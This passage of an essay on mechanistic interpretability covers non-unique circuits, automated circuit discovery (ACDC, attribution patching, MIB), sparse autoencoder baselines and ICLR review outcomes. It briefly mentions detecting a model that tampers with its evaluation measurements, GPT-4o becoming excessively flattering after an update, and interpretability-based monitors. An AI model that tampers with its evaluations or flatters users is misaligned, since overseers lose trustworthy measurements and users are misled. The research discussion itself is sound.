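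Larger networks made the problem worse. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations they found by starting from circuits grew from 38 to 910,000. None of their networks had exactly one explanation, and preferring the smallest circuit did not narrow the choice to one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because it had less spare capacity, but only up to about four tasks.

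These networks have two inputs and very simple tasks, so an explanation has few chances to fail. A language task with thousands of different prompts should rule out far more explanations. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, ICML 2026) found different circuits for IOI in GPT-2. The researchers searched for one circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. With all other connections set to zero, each circuit still ranked the right name above the wrong one on every test prompt. The researchers then found 20 good circuits, which had less in common as the collection grew, and one with just three connections. None of those three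 connections was essential, because the researchers could still find good circuits after ruling out any one of them.

Chen and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop treating a circuit as *the* mechanism behind a task. Their result supports that, but it doesn't establish that GPT-2 normally runs many separate IOI mechanisms side by side. They scored circuits by whether the right name got the higher logit, which is easier than matching the size of the model's logit difference. Their figures also cast doubt on separate mechanisms, because removing the first circuit leaves about 93% of the second one's connections in place but reduces accuracy to 46%, no better than guessing between the names. The few shared connections may matter a great deal, or the second circuit may work only when the rest of the network is turned off. If the latter is true, the search may have assembled a route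 that the intact model does not use.

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) interpret the variety differently in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy a word from earlier in a random sequence, and they varied how common the words were. Circuits for rare and common words looked different, but this is weak evidence of two mechanisms, because circuits for equally common words also differed. In the largest model, two circuits for equally common words shared only about 38% of their combined connections, compared with 37% for words of different frequency.

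The differences hardly affected what the circuits did. Connections found only in one frequency band's circuit helped almost as much with words from other bands. In every model except the smallest, the connections common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers also confirmed that their method could detect a real difference by training small transformers to follow two different rules. Their evidence is strong for copying and somewhat weaker for a second task, subject–verb agreement, on which they ran fewer tests.

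The two 2026 papers are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest. Chen and colleagues deliberately made their circuits differ, while Makou and colleagues repeated an ordinary search and found circuits that varied but shared a common core. In both cases, a list of connections is a poor guide to the mechanism. Two circuits can have different connections and still work the same way, which also affects the comparisons between models and prompts in earlier research.

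Some researchers select particular connections but then test the circuit with every outgoing connection of the chosen components switched on. Makou and colleagues found that this also inflates scores, raising accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. All 75 circuits beat 100 random sets of connections, so a random control would not have revealed that many different circuits were equally good.

### Which numbers should reviewers ask for?

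Reviewers can ask for several useful checks that require no new circuit and little computing. Authors can report the mean absolute error and the spread across prompts from runs they have already done, repeat the test with another ablation method, and compare their circuit with random connected circuits of the same size. These requests fit ICLR's rule that requested experiments should be limited and should help validate existing results. A paper that leaves these numbers out has weak evidence even if its claim is modest.

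Repeating the search takes more work, but is feasible when the search is automatic. Finding Makou and colleagues' 75 circuits took about 736 GPU-hours, or roughly ten each. Authors who find a circuit by hand would have to redo much of the research, so a reviewer could ask them to write "a circuit" rather than "the circuit". Demanding proof that no other circuit exists would be unreasonable, because even a network with six hidden neurons would fail that test. Reviewers also shouldn't set a threshold such as 90%, because changing the ablation method can move a circuit across it.

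Good scores on these measures do not show that an account of what the components do is correct. The IOI circuit, for example, scores well on ordinary prompts, but its three-step algorithm makes the wrong prediction when a prompt repeats both names. When authors claim to know the algorithm, reviewers should ask for a prediction that a rival account would not make. Wang and colleagues gave a good example when they reversed the S-Inhibition Heads' signals and made the model prefer the wrong name.

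Shlegeris would go further and judge work on a model's internals by how well it performs on practical tasks, such as detecting when a model has tampered with the measurements used to evaluate it. That would avoid most of the arguments about scores. But a method can be useful even if its explanation is wrong, and Méloux and colleagues point out that several incompatible explanations may work equally well for prediction or control. Practical tests therefore suit papers that offer a tool, but a claim about how GPT-2 small chooses "Mary" still needs experiments that could disprove it.

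## What should a circuit analysis be compared with?

A reviewer who complains that a circuit paper lacks baselines may be asking whether another search method would have found a better circuit, or how useful the circuit is compared with a simple tool that does the same practical job without explaining any mechanism. Authors can now compare search methods with fairly little effort. A comparison with practical tools makes sense only if the paper promises something practical, and researchers disagree about how many papers should.

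### ACDC turns the case study into a method

Researchers found the early circuits by hand, so a new circuit study had few obvious competitors. That changed with *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, which NeurIPS accepted in 2023 as a spotlight. In it, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues described the routine that earlier case studies had followed and automated one step of it, the search for the connections that matter. Their main algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), works like this:

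1. The researcher chooses a task, a set of prompts and an altered version of each prompt. For IOI, the altered prompts contain three different names.
2. The researcher represents the model as a graph. Its nodes are attention heads and feed-forward sublayers, and each connection carries one node's output to a later node. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections.
3. The program starts at the output and works backwards. At each node, it overwrites the incoming connections one at a time with their values from the altered prompt.
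4. If the model's predictions barely change, the program deletes that connection permanently. Otherwise it restores the connection.
5. The connections that survive are the circuit.

"Barely change" has an exact meaning. The program deletes a connection if

$$D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

where $G$ is the full model, $H$ is the circuit so far and $H_{\text{new}}$ is the same circuit without the connection. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the KL divergence, measures how much two sets of next-word probabilities differ, and is zero if they are identical. A higher threshold $\tau$ gives a smaller circuit.

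ACDC kept 68 connections on the task of choosing a later year, all of which researchers had already found by hand. One run on IOI took eight minutes and kept nine heads, all among the 26 in Wang and colleagues' circuit.

### A score and some rivals

Conmy and colleagues also compared ACDC with other methods, treating the circuits published in earlier case studies as the correct answers. A good method should keep the connections that belong to the published circuit and delete the rest. They scored each method by the area under a curve (AUC) that plots connections correctly kept against those wrongly kept. A perfect method scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0.5.

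They adapted two existing methods as baselines. Subnetwork Probing uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep, with a penalty for keeping too many. HISP (Head Importance Score for Pruning) estimates each component's importance from gradients and keeps the highest-scoring ones. The detailed results cover three published circuits and two small transformers that programmers had built to follow a known algorithm:

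| Task | ACDC | Subnetwork Probing | HISP |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| Choosing a later year | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| Completing Python documentation | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
| Proportion of x's so far (built-in) | 0.679 | 0.525 | 0.679 |
| Reversing a list (built-in) | 0.200 | 0.193 | 0.577 |

These figures average 0.72 for ACDC, 0.71 for HISP and 0.66 for Subnetwork Probing. The paper's main text instead gives 0.596, 0.407 and 0.692 respectively. Those averages appear to predate the authors' fix for a bug that caused HISP's very low result. Anyone who relied on them would have thought that HISP was by far the weakest method and that Subnetwork Probing did better than ACDC.

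ACDC's lead on the three language tasks also depends on the measure it uses to decide what to delete. When Conmy and colleagues replaced KL divergence with the logit difference, ACDC's score on IOI fell from 0.869 to 0.589, below both baselines.

One control from Conmy et al. (2023) deserves wider use. They shuffled weights within a trained network so that it could no longer do the task, then ran the circuit search again. Any circuit that seems to do the task in such a network is an artefact of the method. HISP and Subnetwork Probing sometimes found one, especially when they replaced activations with zeros. ACDC was less prone to this.

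In their course notes, *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Atkinson and Prakash (2024) quote the older averages and call ACDC's results relatively poor. Atkinson still thinks the ACDC paper deserves its reputation, because it showed that researchers could automate circuit discovery and score their methods against known circuits. The corrected figures, in which ACDC barely beats HISP on average, don't undermine that view. The paper gave circuit research a task, a score and competing methods, which reviewers of machine learning papers are used to seeing.

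### A cheaper method does better

ACDC is slow because it has to run the model again for every connection it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimated all the effects at once instead. If $e$ is the value that a connection carries and $L$ is the measure of performance, then

$$L(e_{\text{altered}}) \approx L(e_{\text{original}}) + (e_{\text{altered}} - e_{\text{original}})^{\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial e}$$

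The gradient is the rate at which $L$ changes as the value starts to move, and the formula assumes that rate stays constant. Two forward passes supply the values and one backward pass supplies every gradient. The researcher then ranks the connections by the size of their estimated effect and keeps as many from the top as desired. KL divergence does not work as $L$ here because it is at its minimum of zero when nothing has changed, which makes every gradient zero.

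Syed and colleagues' edge attribution patching matched the published circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks, but it estimated patching effects poorly. On the Python task, its estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects and were typically about twice the true size. A method can rank connections well without measuring their effects accurately, but errors in the published circuits could also have improved its score. Syed and colleagues recommended using attribution patching to narrow the search and then running ACDC on the remaining connections. On the Python task, this combination did better than attribution patching alone.

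Both methods have limits that later researchers tried to overcome. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* describes ACDC as unable to handle models with billions of parameters or more than a few hundred examples. It also points out that attribution patching scores each connection without considering which others are present. The paper's method learns which connections to keep by optimising them together.

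### Problems with the answer key

Hand-found circuits were a reasonable place to start, but a method that reproduces them perfectly also reproduces their mistakes, which can be serious. For example, the researchers who found the Python circuit had suggested which connections mattered but had no software to test them. When Conmy and colleagues built that 37-connection circuit, its average logit difference was −1.6, compared with 0.48 for the full model, so on average it gave a wrong answer a higher logit than the correct one. An ACDC circuit with 98 connections scored 0.32. By this measure the ACDC circuit was much better, but most of its extra connections would count as errors in a comparison with the hand-found circuit.

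Someone also has to translate a published diagram into a list of connections. For IOI, Conmy and colleagues connected every head in one class to every head in the next wherever the diagram had an arrow, which gave 1,041 connections. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists 963 for the same circuit. For the Python circuit, the counts are 37 and 24. A method's score can therefore depend on decisions that the original authors never made.

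When a search finds a head that the published circuit lacks, the score counts it as a false positive, even if the human researchers missed it. At a low threshold, ACDC found IOI's Negative Name Movers along with several heads that Wang and colleagues had not reported. Some of those unreported heads may be irrelevant and others may be omissions, but comparing them with the published circuit can't show which. A method also scores worse if it finds a different circuit that works equally well. And, as Syed and colleagues point out, the comparison doesn't help with tasks that nobody has studied yet, where researchers most need an automatic method.

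*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* showed that which circuit counts as correct also depends on the ablation method. Published circuits are still useful as a check. A method that missed every Name Mover head in the IOI circuit would be suspect, but a small difference in how closely two methods match that circuit means little.

### Fixed tasks and models

*MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, ICML 2025) mostly avoids this answer key by scoring circuits on how well they reproduce the model's behaviour. It covers IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions from the ARC test, with models ranging from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. Everyone uses the same original and altered prompts, and a hidden test set for IOI contains names that the public data lacks.

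A method submits circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections upwards. For each circuit $C$, the benchmark calculates

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component replaced. A circuit that behaves like the full model scores 1. Mueller and colleagues then combine the sizes into two numbers, because researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two different goals. One is the average distance of $f$ from 1, which suits authors who want to explain everything the model does, including the parts that work against the right answer. The other is the average of $f$ itself, which suits authors looking for components that help.

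Here are some results for the distance from 1, where lower is better:

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Object colours, Llama-3.1 8B | Harder ARC questions, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random connections | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Same, with gradients averaged between the two inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
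| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | | |
| Attribution to whole components, gradients averaged | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.67 |

The averaged version, EAP-IG, did best overall. It calculates the gradient at several points between the original and altered prompts, which partly corrects for the curvature that a single gradient misses. Methods that keep or drop whole components did badly, because keeping a component also keeps all its outgoing connections, which uses up much of the size limit.

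Testing exact patching only on GPT-2 small would have made it look like the best method. It came first on IOI in GPT-2 small, where most circuit research has taken place, but did poorly in Qwen. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to perform IOI with a circuit they already knew. Exact patching scored 0.28 at recovering that circuit, while random connections scored 0.44 and the best method scored 0.81. They ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is so slow, which may explain part of the low score.

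Newer methods have improved on some of these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark, in which three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. One team combined the scores of several existing methods, which raised the average of $f$ on IOI in GPT-2 small to 2.43, from 1.85 for EAP-IG. Another team discarded connections that helped on some samples of the data and hurt on others. It matched or slightly beat the best earlier distances on four of the nine combinations of task and model it entered, but its distance on object colours in Llama was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG.

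On average, these circuits moved the logit difference 2.43 times as far as the full model did, which is a success only if the aim is to find components that push towards the right answer.

Even with fixed tests, the circuit with the better score may not be the better circuit. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of circuits of equal size that ACDC, attribution patching and other methods had found in language models. They scored each circuit by how closely its probabilities matched the model's, then checked how often it gave the model's answer on new prompts. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better score gave the model's answer less often than the other circuit did.

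Some disagreement is inevitable, because a tiny change in probability can alter the top answer when two words are nearly tied. The losses were also often small. In a separate experiment, Geng and colleagues randomly changed the IOI circuit, and choosing the wrong circuit of a pair lost an average of 2.75 percentage points. But when they used zeros as replacement values on the task of choosing a later year, the worse circuit had the better score in more than half the pairs, and the average loss was about 25 points. Reviewers therefore shouldn't give much weight to a difference between 0.02 and 0.03 on a leaderboard.

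### What this means for a hand-made circuit

Attribution patching takes little compute, so a reviewer of a new case study can reasonably ask for a comparison with a circuit of the same size that attribution patching finds on the same task. If the automatic circuit is far more faithful, the case study has probably missed something. If the two are about equally faithful, the paper may still be valuable, because attribution patching doesn't show what any of the heads do.

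*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that existing benchmarks mostly test how well a method locates a circuit, while explaining the circuit's components still largely requires human analysis. It proposes a benchmark for AI agents that attempt the explanation, using models whose mechanisms are already known. Until such tests become common, authors who explain a circuit have no standard baseline to compare their explanation with, and a reviewer who demands a leaderboard result is judging how well they located the circuit rather than how well they explained it.

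Reviewers expect authors who propose a new search method to compare it with strong existing methods on the same tasks. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), for example, takes two of the best attribution methods in MIB, changes how they calculate gradients and tests the result on the same tasks.

### Comparison with simpler tools

Many recent papers describe models in terms of features rather than attention heads. The features often come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. Researchers hope that each feature will stand for one recognisable idea. An obvious check is whether these features do better than neurons, the individual numbers in the original vector.

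MIB includes this comparison. It tests whether a method can find where a model stores an intermediate result, such as the carried 1 in 17 + 25. The researcher runs the model on 17 + 25 but replaces the values of the features that supposedly hold the carry with their values from 30 + 47, where nothing carries. If those features do hold the carry, the model should answer 32 instead of 42.

These are the percentages of such swaps that had the predicted effect in Gemma-2 2B, averaged over the model's layers:

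| Intermediate result | Directions learned for the purpose | Neurons | Sparse autoencoder | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to an easier ARC question | 88 | 82 | 70 | 63 |
| Position of the right answer (object colours) | 79 | 56 | 48 | 43 |
| Continent of a city | 75 | 63 | 64 | 48 |
| Carried 1 in addition | 31 | 33 | 32 | 30 |

Sparse autoencoders did no better than neurons overall, and clearly worse on two of these four results. The comparison is fair because Mueller and colleagues used the same procedure to select features from each. The learned directions had an advantage because that method builds its features for the specific result being tested. No method found the carried 1, so the model may not add in the way the researchers assumed.

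Two other studies from 2025 compared sparse autoencoders with methods that need little or no interpretability. *AxBench*, by Wu, Arora and colleagues, tested ways of detecting concepts inside Gemma-2 models and steering the models towards them. Writing a prompt steered the models best, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, compared the autoencoders with ordinary probes, which are simple classifiers that read information from a model's internal vectors. Across 113 datasets, the autoencoders gave no consistent advantage, even in difficult conditions such as scarce data or wrong labels.

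These results count against a paper that offers sparse autoencoder features as a way to detect or control something. Its reviewers should ask for a probe or a prompt as a baseline, and its authors should expect that baseline to be strong. The results matter much less for a study like the IOI paper, which uses no autoencoder and offers no tool. A probe might detect the repeated name in GPT-2 small perfectly, but that would only show that the information is present. It would not test Wang and colleagues' claim that the S-Inhibition Heads use that information to steer the Name Movers.

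### Does interpretability have to be useful?

Some critics would apply a practical test, like the one Shlegeris proposed, to the whole field. They argue that AI is a branch of engineering, where results matter more than understanding, and that interpretability has contributed little to AI's main advances.

In August 2025, Christopher Potts responded to these arguments in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a paper for a meeting that Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire organised. Potts compares doing AI without scientific theories to doing epidemiology without genetics, and lists practical successes of interpretability. Researchers used an early method for visualising networks to build a leading image classifier in 2013, and the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for state space models, an alternative to transformers.

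Induction heads are the most relevant example for case studies, because that work began with a small circuit. The other examples are less relevant. Potts counts informal analysis of how networks behave as interpretability, including the work that led to better ways of representing word order in transformers. The field has clearly been useful under such a broad definition, but a reviewer can accept that and still doubt that analyzing another circuit in GPT-2 small will be useful.

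On safety, Potts largely agrees with the sceptics. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, people noticed from its behaviour, and the company fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody used circuit analysis to find or fix the problem. To judge whether a model was safe to release, Potts would rely mainly on large teams trying to make it misbehave, and would treat interpretability as long-term research for when such tests start to fail.

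The main objection to a practical test is that it would crowd out research that has no obvious use yet. Potts accepts that favouring methods with a clear path to better models could narrow the field, but still thinks doing so is a good bet. Potts also wants deeper theory, more study of problems that people care about, and less reliance on AI safety as the justification. To encourage researchers, Potts points out that people once dismissed number theory and neural networks as irrelevant. These examples are a reason not to reject a whole field, but they are weak support for any particular paper because many other dismissed ideas stayed irrelevant.

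The interpretability team at Anthropic, one of the companies most closely associated with this research, has since shifted its focus from explaining networks completely to safety work with nearer-term results. Jack Lindsey described the change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). Complete explanations had proved hard to achieve, and the team had made more progress with tools that describe a model's internal activity in words. Anthropic already uses monitors based on these tools, although the team does not consider them dependable enough to be the main safeguard.

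This is closer to the safety success that Potts could not find in 2025, but it doesn't come from mapping circuits head by head. It also reflects one company's priorities, whereas ICLR asks its reviewers whether a paper contributes new knowledge. A careful account of how GPT-2 small chooses "Mary" can still meet that standard. But an introduction has become harder to defend if it presents such a circuit as a step towards explaining a large model completely and so making it safe. Authors who make that promise invite a comparison with ordinary behavioural testing, and at present their circuit analysis would probably do worse.

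## How have conference scores for such papers run since 2023?

ICLR's average score has barely changed since 2023, when it was 5.13. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) gives final averages of 5.14 for 2024 and 5.15 for 2025. Interpretability papers seem to have scored about as well as other submissions in 2025, but scores for individual circuit papers ranged from under 4 to 7.5.

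### One researcher's list

The scores for 2025 come from a public spreadsheet by Alice Rigg, an interpretability researcher who skimmed about 4,000 titles of ICLR submissions and copied down the scores of those that looked interesting. Of the first 97 entries, ICLR rejected two without review, and Rigg marked nine as not about interpretability. The other 86 averaged 4.9. Across all of ICLR 2025, the average was 4.78 before rebuttals and 5.15 after them, so there is no sign that reviewers marked interpretability papers down in general. However, Rigg chose papers that looked promising and put the better ones near the top, so a typical interpretability paper may have scored lower.

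These are some of the circuit and toy-model papers on the list. The last column has an entry only where a conference listing confirms that ICLR accepted the paper.

| Paper | Scores | Average | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality | 6, 8, 8, 8 | 7.5 | |
| Arithmetic Without Algorithms | 8, 6, 8, 6, 5 | 6.6 | |
| Interpreting Emergent Planning (Sokoban) | 6, 6, 6, 8 | 6.5 | Oral |
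| Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations (group operations) | 5, 6, 8 | 6.3 | |
| Everything, Everywhere, All at Once | 6, 8, 6, 5 | 6.3 | Accepted |
| Look Before You Leap | 8, 6, 5, 6 | 6.3 | |
| Selective Induction Heads | 6, 5, 6, 8, 5 | 6.0 | |
| Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes | 3, 8, 3, 6 | 5.0 | |
| Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing (IOI) | 5, 6, 3 | 4.7 | |
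| Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning? | 8, 3, 3, 3, 5 | 4.4 | |
| Mechanistic Insights: Circuit Transformations | 3, 3, 8, 1 | 3.8 | |
| Planning in a Recurrent Neural Network (Sokoban) | 5, 3, 3, 3 | 3.5 | |

The two highest-scoring papers here are about large language models, but so are some of the low-scoring ones. Papers on toy models also appear in both halves of the table. Reviewers did not consistently penalise small or artificial networks.

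The list also probably misses some of the most relevant papers, because Rigg searched for words such as "mechanistic", "feature" and "sparse", but not "circuit", and had not yet searched for "grokking". It is unclear when Rigg copied each score. The list gives 3, 10, 8, 8 and 10 for *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, whose final scores were 3, 8, 10, 10 and 10, so Rigg copied at least that entry before a reviewer raised a score.

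Rigg's comments are one reader's opinions and often differ from the reviewers' scores. Rigg described the paper "Arithmetic Without Algorithms" as "Probably bad", and gave 2.9 out of 3 for excitement to a paper on sparse autoencoders that reviewers scored only 3.5 on average. The only paper to get a full 3 was about bilinear networks, and the ML Anthology lists Rigg as a co-author. A remark that "circuit analysis is so 2023" suggests that some specialists had moved on from circuits by then, though it doesn't show that ICLR's reviewers had.

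### Two papers on the same puzzle

The two Sokoban papers make the best comparison because both try to find out whether the same type of network plans ahead. They also share an author, Adrià Garriga-Alonso. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, researchers showed that this type of network, a recurrent network called DRC, could learn to play Sokoban well by trial and error, without a built-in model of the game. It also solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move.

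The higher-scoring paper, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025), first defines planning as forming plans, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and acting on them. The researchers trained probes to predict from the network's activations which way it would next push a box off each square. These probes did far better than probes given only the board.

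They then tested whether the plans control what the network does. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and tried to make the network take the long one by adding the directions that the probes had learned to its activations. In the last layer, this worked 80.6% of the time for a box's route and 98.8% for the player's route. Random directions of similar size worked 4.1% and 27.8% of the time. This is strong evidence that the network acts on its plans. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, since it consists mainly of examples in which a plan changes after running into an obstacle.

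The lower-scoring paper, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), has a broader scope. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues noticed that the network sometimes moves in a circle before touching any box, apparently to gain time for computation. Making it wait six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. They also replaced the network's output stage by hand so that it could play on larger boards, where it solved 59 of 480 levels larger than its training levels in both dimensions.

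| | Bush and colleagues | Taufeeque and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 6, 6, 6, 8 | 5, 3, 3, 3 |
| Main claim | The network plans internally | The network represents a plan and probably searches for a good one |
| Probes | Their own | Similar ones, credited to Bush's team |
| Where they intervened | Hand-made levels with two workable routes | Ordinary levels, at every step |
| Success in redirecting boxes | 80.6% | 43.7% on average, 77.8% if any of three new directions counts |
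| Success in redirecting the player | 98.8% | 7.1% on average, 20.7% if any of three counts |
| Further evidence | Plans appear in training when extra thinking time starts to help; tests on other networks and a second game | Walking in circles; larger boards |

The success rates are probably consistent, though they look contradictory. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network follows its plan for the boxes and uses its plan for its own movements only when the boxes leave the choice open. In the other team's levels, the player had to walk to the boxes before pushing any, so the player's route mattered much more. The network also would not push boxes into dead ends, which lowered the success rate on ordinary levels.

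Several differences between the papers could explain the three-point gap in their average scores. Bush and colleagues make one striking claim and test each part of it, using random directions as a baseline. Taufeeque and colleagues report a series of findings, and their main table of interventions has no random baseline. They credit their probes to Bush and colleagues, which could have made the work look less original. They also say their probe experiments give "very little evidence" that the network searches among plans, which a reviewer may have seen as a missing result rather than as candour.

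Rigg's note, "repost, bad", may mean that the paper scored low because it was a repost. An earlier version, *Planning Behavior in a Recurrent Neural Network That Plays Sokoban*, had appeared at an ICML workshop in 2024. But Rigg also labelled "Look Before You Leap" a repost, and that paper averaged 6.3.

The scores alone cannot show which of these differences mattered. Different people reviewed the two papers. The published version of the higher-scoring paper dates from April 2025, after the decisions, so its authors may have added the extra networks and the second game because reviewers asked for them.

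ICLR lists the higher-scoring paper, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, as an oral presentation. A year later, the conference accepted *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2026), a more detailed study by four of the researchers behind the lower-scoring 2024 paper. They partly reverse-engineered a Sokoban network and found the channels in which it stores future moves. The 2024 paper had already predicted that circuit analysis would reveal more about how the network makes plans, so the team may have done this without prompting from reviewers.

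### Arithmetic and wide disagreement

The two papers on arithmetic averaged 5.0 and 6.3. Judging by their titles, the first gives a fuller explanation of part of a network that does modular addition, and the second tries to unify and verify existing explanations for a broader family of tasks. A reviewer who doesn't follow this research might see the point of the second more easily. But if one of the reviewers who gave the first paper a 3 had given it an 8, its average would have been 6.25, almost the same as the second's.

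Kargaran and colleagues measure disagreement by the average difference between every pair of reviewers:

$$\frac{1}{\binom{n}{2}} \sum_{i<j} |s_i - s_j|$$

where $n$ is the number of reviewers and $s_i$ is the score from reviewer $i$. Converted back to points, their figure for ICLR 2025 before rebuttals is about 1.5. It is 1.0 for each of the Sokoban papers, 2.0 for the paper on group operations, 3.0 for the one on modular addition and 3.5 for "Mechanistic Insights". Rigg's only comment on that last paper was "36 pages, many circuits". Perhaps one reviewer admired the thoroughness and the others gave up on it, but this is a guess. Such splits are fairly common: 20 of the 86 papers had two reviewers at least five points apart.

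Disagreement among reviewers can help or hurt a paper's chances. In *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, Jung, Pyeon and colleagues (2025) studied ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025. Among papers averaging below 5, the accepted ones had more varied scores than the rejected ones, which suggests that one enthusiastic reviewer can occasionally rescue a paper. Among papers averaging between 5 and 6, the accepted ones had less varied scores. The modular addition paper's average score was right on the boundary between these groups.

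### What low scores and successful rebuttals have in common

Most objections to circuit papers also appear in reviews of other machine learning research. Kargaran and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the strengths and weaknesses that reviewers listed for a sample of 4,000 papers from ICLR 2024 and 2025. Reviewers who gave low scores often complained of unclear writing and method descriptions, weak baselines, and too few datasets. Those who gave high scores tended to praise original ideas and sound methods.

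Complaints about novelty best predicted a paper's score, followed by complaints about experiments. The most common novelty complaints were overlap with earlier work, lack of originality and lack of a clear contribution. This fits the idea that borrowed probes hurt the lower-scoring Sokoban paper. But these types of complaint explain only part of a score. A statistical model that used only the number of words reviewers wrote under strengths and weaknesses scored 0.43 at predicting the rating band, where 1 is perfect. Adding the types of complaint raised this only to 0.49.

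Rebuttals usually leave scores unchanged. In 2025, 23% of reviewers' scores rose after rebuttals and about 1% fell. The most common change was from 5 to 6, which crosses the acceptance threshold, followed by 6 to 8 and 3 to 5. Because only some papers gained, nearly 20% of the papers in the top 30% before rebuttals were no longer there afterwards.

Scores rose more often when authors answered reviewers with evidence, such as new experiments, further analysis or a pointer to results already in the paper. Scores tended to stay the same when authors gave vague defences. Simply agreeing or disagreeing with a reviewer was also associated with more increases, while explaining technical details was associated with slightly fewer. The reviewer's initial score and the other reviewers' average score predicted increases better than anything the authors wrote. Reviewers who initially gave a low score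 were more likely to raise it, especially if the other reviewers rated the paper highly.

None of this proves that a good rebuttal raises scores. Authors replied to 96% of the reviews whose scores later rose but only 66% of those whose scores stayed the same, probably because many authors with poor reviews gave up. Jung and colleagues describe prompt, substantial replies as strongly increasing the chance of acceptance, but their data have the same problem. Kargaran and colleagues more cautiously call their results correlational. Their main results also don't separate new experiments from other kinds of evidence, so they don't show whether adding a second model to a circuit study is worth the effort.

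These patterns may not carry over to 2026, because ICLR changed its scale to 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. A reviewer just below the threshold now has to go from 4 to 6 instead of from 5 to 6. AI tools may also have influenced some reviews. Kargaran and colleagues cite a randomised trial of AI feedback on 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025.

### Would other reviewers have agreed?

NeurIPS has twice had two separate committees review the same papers. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) reports that the 2014 committees disagreed about 43 of 166 papers. Each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers and rejected about half of those the other accepted.

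The 2021 experiment was larger. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, give these results for 882 papers:

| Outcome | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both committees accepted | 99 | 11% |
| One accepted and the other rejected | 203 | 23% |
| Both rejected | 462 | 52% |
| Authors withdrew after seeing reviews | 118 | 13% |

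The committees disagreed about fewer papers than the 35% expected if they had accepted papers at random at the same rate, so the reviews carried some information. But each committee rejected about half (50.6%) of the papers that the other accepted. This proportion was almost the same in 2014, so conference growth does not seem to have made decisions more arbitrary.

These results fit machine learning researcher Colin Raffel's suggestion in *Throwback Thursday* (2026) that papers are either clearly bad, clearly outstanding or in a "messy middle" where acceptance is close to a coin flip. At NeurIPS 2021, twice as many papers were accepted by only one of two committees as by both. Many circuit papers on Rigg's list have average scores between 5 and 6.5, a range where different reviewers could easily have changed the outcome.

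The gap between the Sokoban papers is harder to attribute to luck, because each paper's reviewers largely agreed with one another. Even so, for 24 papers at NeurIPS 2021, two committees were each unanimous but reached opposite decisions. The committees agreed even less on which papers to highlight. One picked 29 of the duplicated papers for an oral or spotlight and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. One Sokoban paper's oral slot is therefore weaker evidence of its quality than its four favourable scores.

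## What do authors gain and lose by writing for reviewers, and where else do they publish?

Acceptance depends partly on luck, so authors have to decide how much time to put into pursuing it. Nanda thought that submitting the grokking paper to ICLR had improved it but was unsure whether the effort had been worthwhile. Researchers in this field also have well-established alternatives to conferences, because much of the field developed on blogs and forums. These alternatives are often faster and give authors more room, but most don't guarantee that anyone will check the work.

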